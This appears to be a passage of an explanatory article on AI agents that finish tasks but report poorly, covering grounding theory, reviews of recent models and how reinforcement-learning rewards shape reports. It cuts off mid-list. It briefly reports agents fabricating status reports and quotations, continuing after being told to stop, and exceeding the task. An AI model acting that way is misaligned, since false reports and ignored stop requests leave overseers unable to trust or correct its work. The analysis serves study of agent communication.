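# Capable AI agents that communicate poorly: task completion, communication quality and the training behind them

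## What makes a capable agent hard to work with

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. The best agents of 2026 can work alone for hours or days and finish jobs that would take a skilled person at least as long. But some of them write reports that their users cannot follow, fall silent while they work, or ask questions at the wrong moments. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers who build on that model, describes runs that last several days and text that can become hard to follow after long work.

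An invented example shows the problem on a small scale. A web shop's payment system has begun to charge some customers twice. At seven in the evening the engineer in charge asks an agent to find the fault and fix it, then goes home. The agent works through the night, runs several hundred commands and repairs the system. In the morning the engineer finds this:

A capable agent is hard to work with when its reports use abbreviations and labels the reader doesn't know. Suppose an agent fixes a billing bug and reports, "RC: gw timeout → retry → new ikey → 2x charge (path B). Fix: pin ikey @ enq, T3 green x50. 212 ghosts → quar. table, R2 blocked on you. Live n/t." The first part appears to mean that a gateway timeout triggered a retry with a new idempotency key, which caused a double charge, and that the agent fixed this by setting the key when the request is queued. But the agent never defines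 "path B", "T3", "ghosts" or "R2", so the reader can't tell what the agent needs from them. They could also miss that the fix hasn't been tested live, which is probably what "Live n/t" means.

A plain version of the same report might read:

> I found and fixed the fault that charged some customers twice. When the bank was slow to answer, our system sent the charge again under a new reference number, and the bank treated it as a second purchase. A repeated charge now keeps its original reference number. The test I wrote to reproduce the fault passed 50 times in a row, but I have not tried the fix against the bank's live system. Before the fix, 212 customers paid twice. I moved the duplicate charges to a separate table but have not refunded anyone, because I cannot undo a refund. Should I refund them?

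The agent made up the labels "Path B", "T3", "ghosts" and "R2" during the night. Its short report is accurate and leaves out very little, and an engineer could probably work out the first line with some effort. The second line matters most, because 212 people won't get their money until somebody guesses that "R2" means refunds.

Task completion is whether the agent did the requested work. Here it did, whichever report the engineer receives. Communication quality is how well the agent's questions, updates and reports let the user understand, check and direct that work. It has four parts, and an agent can do well on some and poorly on others.

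The first is a report that a newcomer can follow, since the user has been away all night and missed most of what happened. The second is updates during the work. A one-line message at midnight naming the suspected cause would have let the engineer object before the agent built a repair on it. The third is asking questions when the answers matter. The agent should ask the engineer about the refund decision, but it can name a test file without asking. The fourth is that the agent's statements match what it did. "Live n/t", for "not tested on the live system", is accurate but hard for a newcomer to understand. A fluent paragraph claiming a live test that never happened would be worse, because nothing in it would prompt the engineer to check.

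*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) covers much of the same ground in a list of twelve challenges. It says an agent should convey, among other things, what it is doing now, whether it reached the goal and what side effects it caused. It also warns against too much communication, giving the example of an email assistant that asks about tone and length for every message, though the user settled both long ago.

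### How an agent runs

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, passes on messages and decides what the user sees. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times, until the model produces a message and no further tool call. That message is the final report, and it returns control to the user.

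The model also writes reasoning text, working notes that it makes before and between actions. Users see only part of this text or none of it. In Codex, the harness receives a short summary, plus the full reasoning in encrypted form.

Everything the model reads and writes in one step must fit into its context window, a fixed limit on the amount of text. When a long job exceeds this limit, Codex compacts the conversation, replacing the history with a shorter version and continuing from there. By the morning after an overnight job, even the model may be working from a condensed record of the previous evening.

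With this design, the model's prompt contains the commands, their output and the labels, or at least a summary of them, while the engineer may have only the last message. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the changed code, and the message marks the end of the turn. In the basic loop, asking the user a question also ends the turn, so an agent that asks about refunds at two in the morning does no more work until the user replies, probably hours later.

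### Two kinds of training

Before a model runs in such a loop, it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and developers then train it further. Two methods of further training matter here.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks. Each complete attempt, from the request to the last step, is called a rollout and earns a score, called the reward. Training makes the behaviour in high-scoring rollouts more likely. The reward is verifiable when an automatic check of the result computes it, for example by running the payment system's tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train agents directly in the digital environments where they will work. They note that models without such training could follow instructions and react to feedback, but that earlier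 methods finished fewer than half the tasks on demanding benchmarks.

*Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* describes a practical advantage of verifiable results. If a program can compare the outcome with a known correct answer, developers depend less on simulated users, which are language models playing the person who made the request. But a rollout may then include nobody who has to read the report. If the check looks only at the payment tests, both overnight reports earn the same reward.

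In preference training, people, or models standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better, and the training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. A judge would very probably pick the plain overnight report, but a judge who sees only the two messages cannot tell whether the test really passed 50 times. Bansal and colleagues also point out that Direct Preference Optimization, a common form of this training, fits the model to aggregate preferences and can miss what an individual user needs.

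Companies seldom publish the rewards they train with. Researchers can experiment on models they train themselves, but any account of how training shaped a particular commercial agent is partly inference.

### Common ground, and how a night's work wears it away

Grounding, a concept that the psychologists Clark and Brennan describe in *Grounding in Communication* (1991), best explains what went wrong in the payment example. It is the work of adding to common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know they share. In their account, a contribution to a conversation requires both an utterance and evidence that the listener has understood it, such as a nod, a "yeah" or a fitting answer. The two people continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their purpose. This standard, called the grounding criterion, varies with the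 purpose, so a telephone number needs word-for-word confirmation but gossip does not.

Common ground also makes abbreviation possible. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) describe two anaesthetists who discuss a patient's unstable heart rate in about ten words. They need no more than that to correct a misreading and start on a diagnosis, though an outsider would understand none of it. So shorthand can work well, but it fails when the reader lacks the history behind it.

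Klein and colleagues divide common ground into what the parties bring with them, the events they have been through together, and the present state of the work. At seven in the evening the engineer and the agent are reasonably well placed on all of these: they have the same request and the same code. From then on events pile up on one side only. The agent tries "path A", drops it, names "path B", and writes tests numbered one to three. None of this joins the shared history, because only one party was present. (Bansal and colleagues use "common ground" for agents in a deliberately practical sense, as alignment about the state of the work, without supposing that agents understand as people do. Nothing here requires more than that.)

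Klein and colleagues also describe how such gaps stay hidden. One party assumes that the other knows something. The other does not know it or realise there is anything to ask about, and the first party takes the silence as confirmation. In one case, an airline dispatcher had rerouted a flight to Miami around a line of thunderstorms, but the next air traffic control centre put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming that the controllers knew about the weather, and ended up circling behind the storms until fuel ran low and the crew flew through them. The payment example could go the same way on a smaller scale. If the engineer writes back "great, thanks", her reply does not show that she did not understand "R2".

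People catch many of these failures early in live conversation but not in a written report. Clark and Brennan observe that email is harder to understand than talk because readers must reconstruct the context, and that repairing a misunderstanding takes far more effort when the reply comes later. But the writer of an email can take time to plan and revise without burdening anyone. By that reasoning, an agent's final report should be among the most careful things it writes. The two-line report instead saves the agent about a hundred words and leaves the engineer to reconstruct the context.

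Some evidence suggests that language models are prone to this mistake. In 2024, Shaikh and colleagues compared model-written turns with human ones across several dialogue datasets. According to *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), the models did less than people to establish understanding and seemed to presume common ground instead. The 2024 study concerned conversation, not overnight work, and models have changed a great deal since.

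### What the user loses

An engineer who cannot follow the overnight report cannot check the repair without redoing much of the investigation. She also cannot correct a wrong assumption that she never saw, and she takes a risk if she builds on the result. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the first of these problems measurable by defining verifiability as the expected agreement between a person's judgement of an agent's output and the true verdict on it. A flawless repair can therefore have poor verifiability if the user cannot tell that it is flawless. The work is a position paper and relies more on argument than on measurement. It cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half of those users did not trust the output, though bad code would cause distrust just as bad reports would.

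In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and more accurately but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Most of the agent group's advantage disappeared when both groups had to extend their games without the agent. Once the researchers accounted for a student's background and tool, accuracy on the first task barely helped predict whether the student understood the code.

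This is good evidence that an agent can finish work without its users understanding it. It is weaker evidence about communication, because the users already had summaries and a view of every change, and writing code may teach people about it in a way that no report can match. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, a model well behind those of late 2026.

Teams that use agents can lose their shared understanding of the work. Lindley and colleagues studied a machine learning group of seven whose members came to interpret the same goal differently between meetings. Members reported that using agents made this worse, because the agents produced output faster than anyone could understand it. In a second team, which worked with biological data, an agent asked members structured questions before any analysis began, and three people once gave three different answers to the same question. These are small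 interview and observation studies, which the researchers call illustrative, but the second case shows that a well-timed question can reveal a disagreement before an agent writes code that depends on one interpretation.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of capable agents that communicate poorly often conflate three claims. The weakest is that agents sometimes complete tasks well but communicate poorly. Clear examples are enough to establish this, even if task completion and good communication usually go together. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) cites some evidence that they do, an observational study by Kumar and colleagues in which developers who communicated more with their agent also completed more tasks. That result is about the amount of communication rather than its quality, and it does not show which caused the other.

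A stronger claim is that training causes the gap. Bad reports alone cannot show this, since they could also result from a harness that hides messages, a vague request or a long job. The best test is to train otherwise similar models with different rewards and compare how they write.

The strongest claim is that improving either task completion or communication must worsen the other. A single training method that improves both would refute it, but not the milder claim that clearer communication usually reduces task completion somewhat in practice. The trade-off may also differ between parts of communication. Rewriting the overnight report adds very little work, about a hundred words after several hundred commands, while stopping at two in the morning to ask about refunds could halt work for the rest of the night.

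## What developers and users reported about recent agents

### GPT-5.2 and Altman's explanation

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and aimed it at people who use AI for professional work. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), also recommended the model for "long-running agents" and listed gains in spreadsheets, presentations, code, tool use and multi-step projects. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 outperformed people who work in the relevant industries on GDPval, a benchmark of well-specified professional tasks.

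The first complaints came within a day, and most concerned personality. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* (2025) collects posts from a Reddit thread in which users called the model "too corporate", "boring" and "robotic". These posts are weak evidence. TechRadar's writer noted that unhappy users are louder than the rest of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, and doubted that anyone had used the model long enough to judge it. A dull tone is also a different fault from an unclear report, since a warmer tone in the overnight report about the payment system would not have told the engineer what "R2" meant.

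Early in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions from developers at an event that OpenAI posted on its forum as *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*. Someone raised feedback that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up", according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into making the model "super good at intelligence, reasoning, coding, engineering", a choice he still defended, and that with limited bandwidth the company sometimes concentrated on one thing and neglected another. He hoped that later GPT-5 versions would write much better than GPT-4.5 had.

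The two launch announcements fit this account. Search Engine Journal notes that OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a model that "feels more natural" to talk to and helps people improve their writing. OpenAI mentioned writing only briefly in the GPT-5.2 announcement, saying that one version of the model was better at technical writing.

Altman's admission is fairly strong evidence of the fault, since he had little reason to concede one that didn't exist. His explanation is vaguer, because he didn't specify whether "effort" meant staff time, computing power, training data or the choice of rewards. Neglect would explain why writing failed to improve, but it doesn't obviously explain why a later model wrote worse than an earlier one. Perhaps GPT-4.5 wrote unusually well because OpenAI built it with writing in mind, and GPT-5.2, which followed GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, never had that skill.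 Or perhaps heavy training on code and reasoning made the prose worse. Altman's answer is consistent with both explanations, which call for different remedies.

TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2* took his remarks to suggest that OpenAI will always have to sacrifice some parts of ChatGPT to improve others. Altman's claim was narrower. He said "sometimes", promised better writing within the same series of models, and added that even models built for coding should "write well, too". He was describing a shortage of attention, which a company can fix by changing its priorities. Nothing he said at the town hall establishes that improving a model's code makes its prose worse, a conflict that would be much harder to fix.

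He was also answering a question about prose in general, whereas later complaints are mostly about the reports an agent writes after hours of unattended work.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

By September 2026 OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra, and two experienced users published nearly opposite verdicts on it within two days of each other.

In *Astra for Coding*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes a weekend experiment in which he asked the model to build a variant of the programming language Python and left every workflow decision to it. The model could start helper agents and keep its own notes. When he switched it off after 35 hours, the agents had exchanged around 1,400 messages and added a net 75,000 lines of code in 79 commits, at a cost of about $1,200 at OpenAI's usage prices. He judged that they had delivered nothing of value.

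Much of Ronacher's complaint is about legibility. The agents often ignored the editing tool in their harness and changed files with dense, improvised scripts, so he could hardly follow a change as it happened and had to compare the files afterwards. Task names in the agents' notes began as 1, 2 and 3 and ended as "8b2c2b3". The agents also used this cramped style in code that they saved permanently. Ronacher found that two of their tests took 10% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than the same tests in normal formatting. As an outsider, he suspects that OpenAI's training rewards finishing tasks and using few tokens, and gives little weight to whether a person can understand the result.

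The weekend run is an imperfect example of the pattern, because the work failed along with the communication, and Ronacher concedes that prompting a model like that was "stupid". It is stronger evidence that he met the same habits when he used Astra for ordinary programming, and that similar experiments with earlier models had usually left him with software that was imperfect but "digestible". He found the problem milder in Pi, a different harness from OpenAI's Codex, where he mostly saw Astra use the editing tool. Some of what he disliked therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model.

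Pawel Jozefiak, who runs a personal agent that works while he sleeps, was happy with GPT-6 Astra. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) declares his bias towards Anthropic's Claude models but still rates Astra "a level above". He had been nearly as impressed by Claude Fable 5 in June. He praised its knowledge, how well it picked the right thing out of a large context, and how rarely he had to fix its output.

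These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Astra impressed Jozefiak most at operating his computer, where a person can often see whether the job is done. Ronacher also liked its computer use, and its work reverse engineering his robot vacuum, but he had to review and maintain the code it wrote. Jozefiak's praise for Fable 5 isn't about its reports either, and someone who seldom needs to correct an agent's results has less reason to read closely how it got them. Reviews like these show that an agent can suit one job and frustrate someone doing another, but they aren't enough to judge how well Astra communicates in general.

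OpenAI released its next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, and this time Altman acknowledged a shortcoming at launch. He wrote that the new models were very smart but that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with", which it would prioritise in upcoming releases. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review in his newsletter. Like the town-hall answer about GPT-5.2, the statement mentions capability first and then promises to improve the rest. The two remarks differ in scope, though, because "nice to work with" could refer to prose, tone, or how well a model understands a request.

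Mowshowitz himself complains mainly about the last of these. He writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it often goes beyond the task. He says the feedback he saw was mostly negative, though a minority liked the model. This feedback has the same weakness as the Reddit thread about GPT-5.2, because it comes from people who chose to comment, but those he quotes include researchers and developers who test many models.

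The Chinese technology site ifanr independently reached a similar verdict in *深度实测 GPT-6.2* (2026), a hands-on test whose headline translates roughly as "strong is truly strong, and hard to use is truly hard to use". The reviewer found the model excellent at 3D modelling, games and web design, but weak at writing, communication and carrying out long tasks. If the model also did poorly on long tasks, some of the frustration may come from the quality of its work and not only from how it communicates.

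The research firm SemiAnalysis, however, reported that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment portion of the GDPx benchmark, about four times the previous best of 9.3%, set by Claude Fable 5.2. Astra also took first place overall. Much of the alignment gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz, who relays the figures, doubts that such metrics capture what matters. Still, asking before a consequential step is part of good communication, and Astra seems to have done this better than Claude Fable 5.2, whose prose is clearer.

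### Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has published more detail about how its Fable models write, largely because it produces guides for developers who build products on them. These guides are more trustworthy about the models' faults than about their strengths, because Anthropic has an incentive to flatter its models but has to describe faults accurately enough for customers to work around them.

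Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Anthropic compares it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and reports that it keeps track of its instructions during goal-directed runs lasting several days. Early testers said it needed only one pass to build systems that had previously taken them days of iteration. Anthropic also found it much more dependable at delegating work to other agents and staying in communication with them.

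Communication with people was less reliable. After many tool calls and with a long context, Fable 5 can write in what Anthropic calls "dense arrow-chain shorthand". It can also go deep into implementation detail, use overly technical phrasing and refer to reasoning the user never saw. The invented report at the start has most of these faults.

Anthropic limits the warning to extended or agentic conversations. Elsewhere in the guide, it credits Fable 5 with professional-grade documents and slides, so the model could evidently write for a reader. Its writing suffered after long work, when its reports could be too compressed to follow. This is a narrower problem than the general decline that Altman conceded for GPT-5.2. Without guidance, Fable 5 also sometimes wrote too much, surveying options it would not pursue and explaining causes at length, especially at settings that make it think longer.

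In Anthropic's tests, instructing Fable 5 to check each claim against the tools' actual output "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to provoke them. This implies that without the instruction, Fable 5 sometimes reported progress it had not made, at least on those tasks. Anthropic gives no rate for these false reports or for the unreadable text, so its phrase "can produce" could describe a common problem or a rare one.

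Outside reviewers also described agents that were capable but hard to understand. In *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) recall that the first Fable was the strongest coding model their media company, Every, had tried. They nicknamed it a "warp drive", but also found it "slow and hard to understand" and suited to people already deeply committed to AI. They were no happier talking to Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, two other Anthropic models of the period, so the difficulty was not limited to Fable, the model that worked longest.

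Fable 5.1 followed at the start of September. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports gains in capability over Fable 5 at every effort setting, with the largest at the highest settings. It also reports "few stock phrases and little unexplained jargon", so that complaint about Fable 5 had largely gone away. But in some cases the prose was denser than before, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. An engineer might have to read an overnight report written this way twice, even if they knew every word in it.

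Two other changes made Fable 5.1 worse for readers. It writes fewer updates during long work than Fable 5 by default, and users sometimes receive a final message that covers only the last step. Anthropic also found it more likely than Fable 5 to repeat passages from documents without marking them as quotations. The first problem depends partly on the product around the model, because users see the short notes that Fable 5.1 writes between tool calls only if the developer has turned on a setting to receive them. Reviewers using different software could therefore disagree about how often the model gives updates.

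Parrott and Shipper used Fable 5.1 for about a week before publishing on launch day. They called it the strongest coding model they had used and wrote that it ran for days on coding problems that Fable 5 had failed to solve. Shipper is the clearest example of a practitioner who found a very capable agent easy to work with. His first message to colleagues about it was "I can actually understand what it's saying."

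The outputs Parrott measured read at a lower school-grade level than those of Opus 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is useful, but she gives no such figure for Fable 5, so it can't confirm that Fable improved between versions. Grade-level formulas also mostly measure word and sentence length, so an unclear message like "R2 blocked on you" would score as very easy reading.

The same reviewers found that the model wrote more clearly but still didn't reliably follow instructions. They asked for 1,000 words and got 1,288, and asked for eight to twelve quotations and got 43. In one check, five of 27 quotations weren't in the source. At the highest effort setting, Fable 5.1 kept working when Shipper asked it to stop and explain what it was doing. The invented quotations are arguably the worst of these faults, because they are easy to miss in fluent prose.

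Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The evidence on its clarity is one sentence in Anthropic's announcement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models "communicate more clearly than past Fable and Mythos models". (Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.) The announcement makes much more concrete claims about capability, including that the model completed a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and designed three working electronic devices.

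Anthropic does not say there how many testers it asked, what they read or how they judged it. A vendor also chooses its testers and which of their remarks to publish. The past Fable models used for comparison include the one whose shorthand Anthropic had warned about, so the standard was modest. The sentence may still be true, but it doesn't establish how large the improvement was or whether it extended to the reports written after a long job.

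Independent use only partly supports Anthropic's claim about clarity. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats the claim and recommends Fable 5.2 for the hardest, longest and most complex tasks, but for editing he prefers the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, which he considers "actively better there". He also notes that Opus 5.5 still scores higher on two benchmarks in which a judge rates the finished document, while Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects. Anthropic's best model for difficult work was apparently not its best model for prose, even after the improvement. However, a model could be better at editing someone's essay and worse at reporting on a night of debugging, or the reverse.

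### Whether capability and clarity rose together

According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1, released only about three months after Fable 5, could take on harder and longer jobs and used less unexplained jargon. That is enough to reject the theory that greater capability and longer autonomous work unavoidably make an agent's reports unreadable.

The sequence of releases does not show that the prose improved without any loss of capability. Each release probably changed many things at once, and Fable 5.2 was also faster and cheaper than its predecessor. Suppose a new round of training could have raised capability by ten points, but Anthropic gave up two of them to get better prose. Users would see a model that was eight points more capable and also clearer, and they could not know about the other two points. Only a controlled training comparison could reveal such a loss, and a series of commercial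 releases does not include one.

These reports also give little reason to expect clarity to improve by itself as models get stronger. OpenAI's new models had top scores close to those of Fable and Opus on most of the launch benchmarks that Mowshowitz reviewed, but users complained about Astra, and OpenAI conceded that it had more work to do. The simplest reading is that clarity improves when a developer works on it, as Altman's remark about limited bandwidth suggests. For the Fable models this is an inference, because the documents do not explain what Anthropic changed in training between versions.

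These reports also don't use a common scale. The evidence for Fable 5 is a warning to developers. For Fable 5.1, it is a comparison in a guide and a week of use at one company. For Fable 5.2, it is the opinion of testers whom Anthropic does not name. To compare the models properly, researchers would give all three the same long jobs in the same harness and show only the final reports to people who had not watched the agents work. Those readers would have to explain what the agent did, what it left undone and what it needed from them.

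## What happens when training rewards only the finished task

Commercial model releases don't include controlled comparisons of training methods, but some researchers have trained copies of one model with different rewards and compared the results. The math used to update a model based on rewards is also public.

### From a reward to a changed model

Suppose a developer trains an agent on the faulty payment system from the opening example. A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task.

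The training software gives the model the same request several times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the rollouts differ. One may keep the original reference number when it repeats a charge, while another may switch off repeated charges altogether. An automatic check runs the payment tests on each result and awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The software then compares each reward with the rest of the group, using a formula that appears in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026):

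$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. The rollout's advantage, $A_i$, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The software then adjusts the model to make text from rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and text from rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and often adds a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model.

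When two rollouts in a group of four repair the system and two fail, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. One successful rollout might end with the shorthand report and the other with the plain one, but both have an advantage of +1, so training doesn't favour either report. If all four rollouts succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, however much the reports differ.

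Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, that training on the outcome alone gives every token the agent wrote in a rollout the same advantage. A useful question, a mistake and its later repair all get equal credit. In the payment example, "R2 blocked on you" would get the same +1 as the line of code that stopped the double charges.

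### A small charge for length

Suppose the developer also wants short reports and subtracts 0.0005 from the reward for each token in the final report. A 60-token shorthand report loses 0.03, and a 220-token plain one loses 0.11. Training now favours shorthand, although the developer only asked for brevity. If the developer also has a judge score each report's clarity from 0 to 1 and adds 0.2 times that score to the reward, training favours the plain report as long as it scores more than 0.4 higher than the shorthand one.

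| Final report | Tokens | Success minus length charge | Clarity score | Reward with 0.2 × clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | 60 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 1.01 |
| Plain | 220 | 0.89 | 0.9 | 1.07 |

The weight on clarity also has to be large enough. With these numbers, the plain report earns a higher total reward than the shorthand only if that weight is above about 0.11. A developer who set it at 0.1 would be rewarding clarity but still training the agent to write shorthand.

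Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small length penalty a large effect. Without the clarity reward, a group that contains only these two successful rollouts has an average reward of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as those between success and failure in the earlier group. If the group also includes two failed rollouts with the same two reports, the successful ones get advantages of about 1.08 and 0.92, and the difference in length hardly matters. The penalty therefore has its greatest effect on tasks that the model already solves every time.

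Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, avoids this when training its own model. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team does not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so would give small differences in behaviour far too much weight whenever all the rollouts were equally correct. Without that division, the advantages in the two-rollout group would be only +0.04 and −0.04.

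### Unrewarded, penalised or useful

In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, clarity itself earns no reward. If clear reports are equally common among successes and failures, training encourages and discourages them equally on average. One might therefore expect the agent to keep its existing writing habits.

An experiment with much smaller models suggests otherwise. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained language models from scratch on mathematical material that included worked solutions in several formats, some as program code and some in prose, and then trained them further on school maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A model with 150 million parameters soon wrote almost all its solutions in one format, while a model with a billion parameters, built from the same material, came to favour prose instead.

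The winning format was usually the most accurate one, so style had some bearing on the reward. But when the researchers doubled the amount of one kind of code in the starting material, the small model settled on that kind even though another had been more accurate, and its overall accuracy fell. In another run, a model even settled on one type of quotation mark. When the researchers made the penalty for drifting from the starting model ten times stronger, some prose solutions survived and the final accuracy was about the same.

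The experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can narrow a model's style considerably, and not always towards the best style available. These models had no user and wrote no reports, but an agent's reports could drift in the same way, becoming better or worse.

Communication suffers more when it lowers the score. A length penalty can cause this, but a penalty can also arise without anyone writing one. Suppose the agent stops in the middle of a rollout to ask which of two repairs the engineer prefers, but nobody in the training environment can answer. The rollout ends with the system still broken and scores 0. After many such rollouts, the agent will ask less often, even though the reward includes no explicit penalty for questions.

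The same process can preserve communication when the task depends on it. During long rollouts, Cursor's model summarises its own work so it can continue within its limited context window, and the final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions. Summaries that lose vital information tend to lead to failure, so training makes them less likely. Cursor found that these summaries led to fewer errors than a separate prompt for condensing the history. The reward improves the summaries without scoring their clarity, but their only reader during training is the model that wrote them. A summary that mentions "path B" works if the model can still use the label, but an engineer who reads it the next morning may not know what it refers to.

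A simulated user can also make communication necessary, but only if it doesn't reveal too much. *UserProxyBench* (2026) compares seven language models in the role of the user. In successful runs, when the simulated user revealed more than it was supposed to, the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls but earned the same reward. An agent trained with such users could therefore earn full reward without learning to ask, though the researchers did not test this prediction by training agents on these conversations.

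### Paying people for what an employer can measure

Economists have modeled the same problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and ability to speak and write well.

In the model, a worker (economists say "agent") divides effort between several tasks. Effort benefits the employer but is a burden to the worker. The employer cannot see the effort, only imperfect measurements of some of its results, and pays a fixed wage plus a commission based on those measurements. The worker chooses the effort that best balances pay against the burden.

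For two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, the best commission is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the employer's benefits from slightly more effort on tasks 1 and 2. $C_{12}$ describes how effort on one task changes how tiring additional effort on the other is, while $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as effort on it increases. In the denominator, $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the measurement error.

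If the tasks compete for the worker's time, $C_{12}$ is positive, which reduces the numerator and lowers the best commission. The commission falls further when the unmeasured task is more valuable. If effort on one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the employer should pay a higher commission, because paying for the measured task also encourages the unmeasured one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate the extreme case with a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without them. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the owner wishes. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder would put all that effort into finishing on time. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't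 mind risk.

For an agent, passing the payment tests is the measured task and explaining the repair is the unmeasured one. In the model, the effect on communication depends on whether it competes with the task or helps it, so communication can suffer in one training environment and not in another.

The economic result assumes limited attention, so time spent on one task makes the other harder. But a language model in training doesn't save effort for itself as a worker does, and writing 160 extra tokens after several hundred commands takes almost nothing away from the repair. The writing and the repair compete mainly when the developer penalizes length or the agent is running out of context.

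The builder's remedy, a fixed wage, does not carry over to training either. A builder on a fixed wage keeps working, but a fixed reward gives every rollout an advantage of zero, so training has no effect. A model also can't reconsider what to do when the reward changes, as a worker can when offered a new contract. It starts with habits from earlier training, and GRPO can only select among the rollouts those habits produce. If every rollout in a group ends with an equally cryptic report, adding a reward for clarity leaves their advantages unchanged.

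### One model trained with and without rewards for communication

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. The researchers trained several versions of Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model with 36 billion parameters, and varied the reward.

The agents trained on two tasks. In the coding task, they read a bug report and named the functions that a programmer would need to edit. The test used 488 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, and measured how well the agent's list matched the correct one. In the research task, agents searched documents to answer difficult questions, with 450 questions for training and 100 for testing.

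The researchers then made the requests underspecified by having a language model rewrite each one to keep its purpose but drop most of the details. This cut the average coding request from 194 words to 11. The agent could ask a simulated user for the missing details. During training, GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played this user and was given the full request.

Each simulated user also had one of 20 preferences about questions. Some were realistic, such as wanting short questions, one question at a time, multiple-choice questions or no questions. Others tested whether the agent could follow odd instructions, such as writing only in capital letters, avoiding commas or including a joke. The researchers trained the agent on 12 preferences and kept the other eight for testing.

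The full reward added three parts together:

- **Task.** An automatic check scored the result.
- **Asking.** The agent gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy for the user, meaning that the original request contained the answers. It lost 0.1 for each question the user could not or would not answer, and 0.5 for each one that forced the user to look elsewhere.
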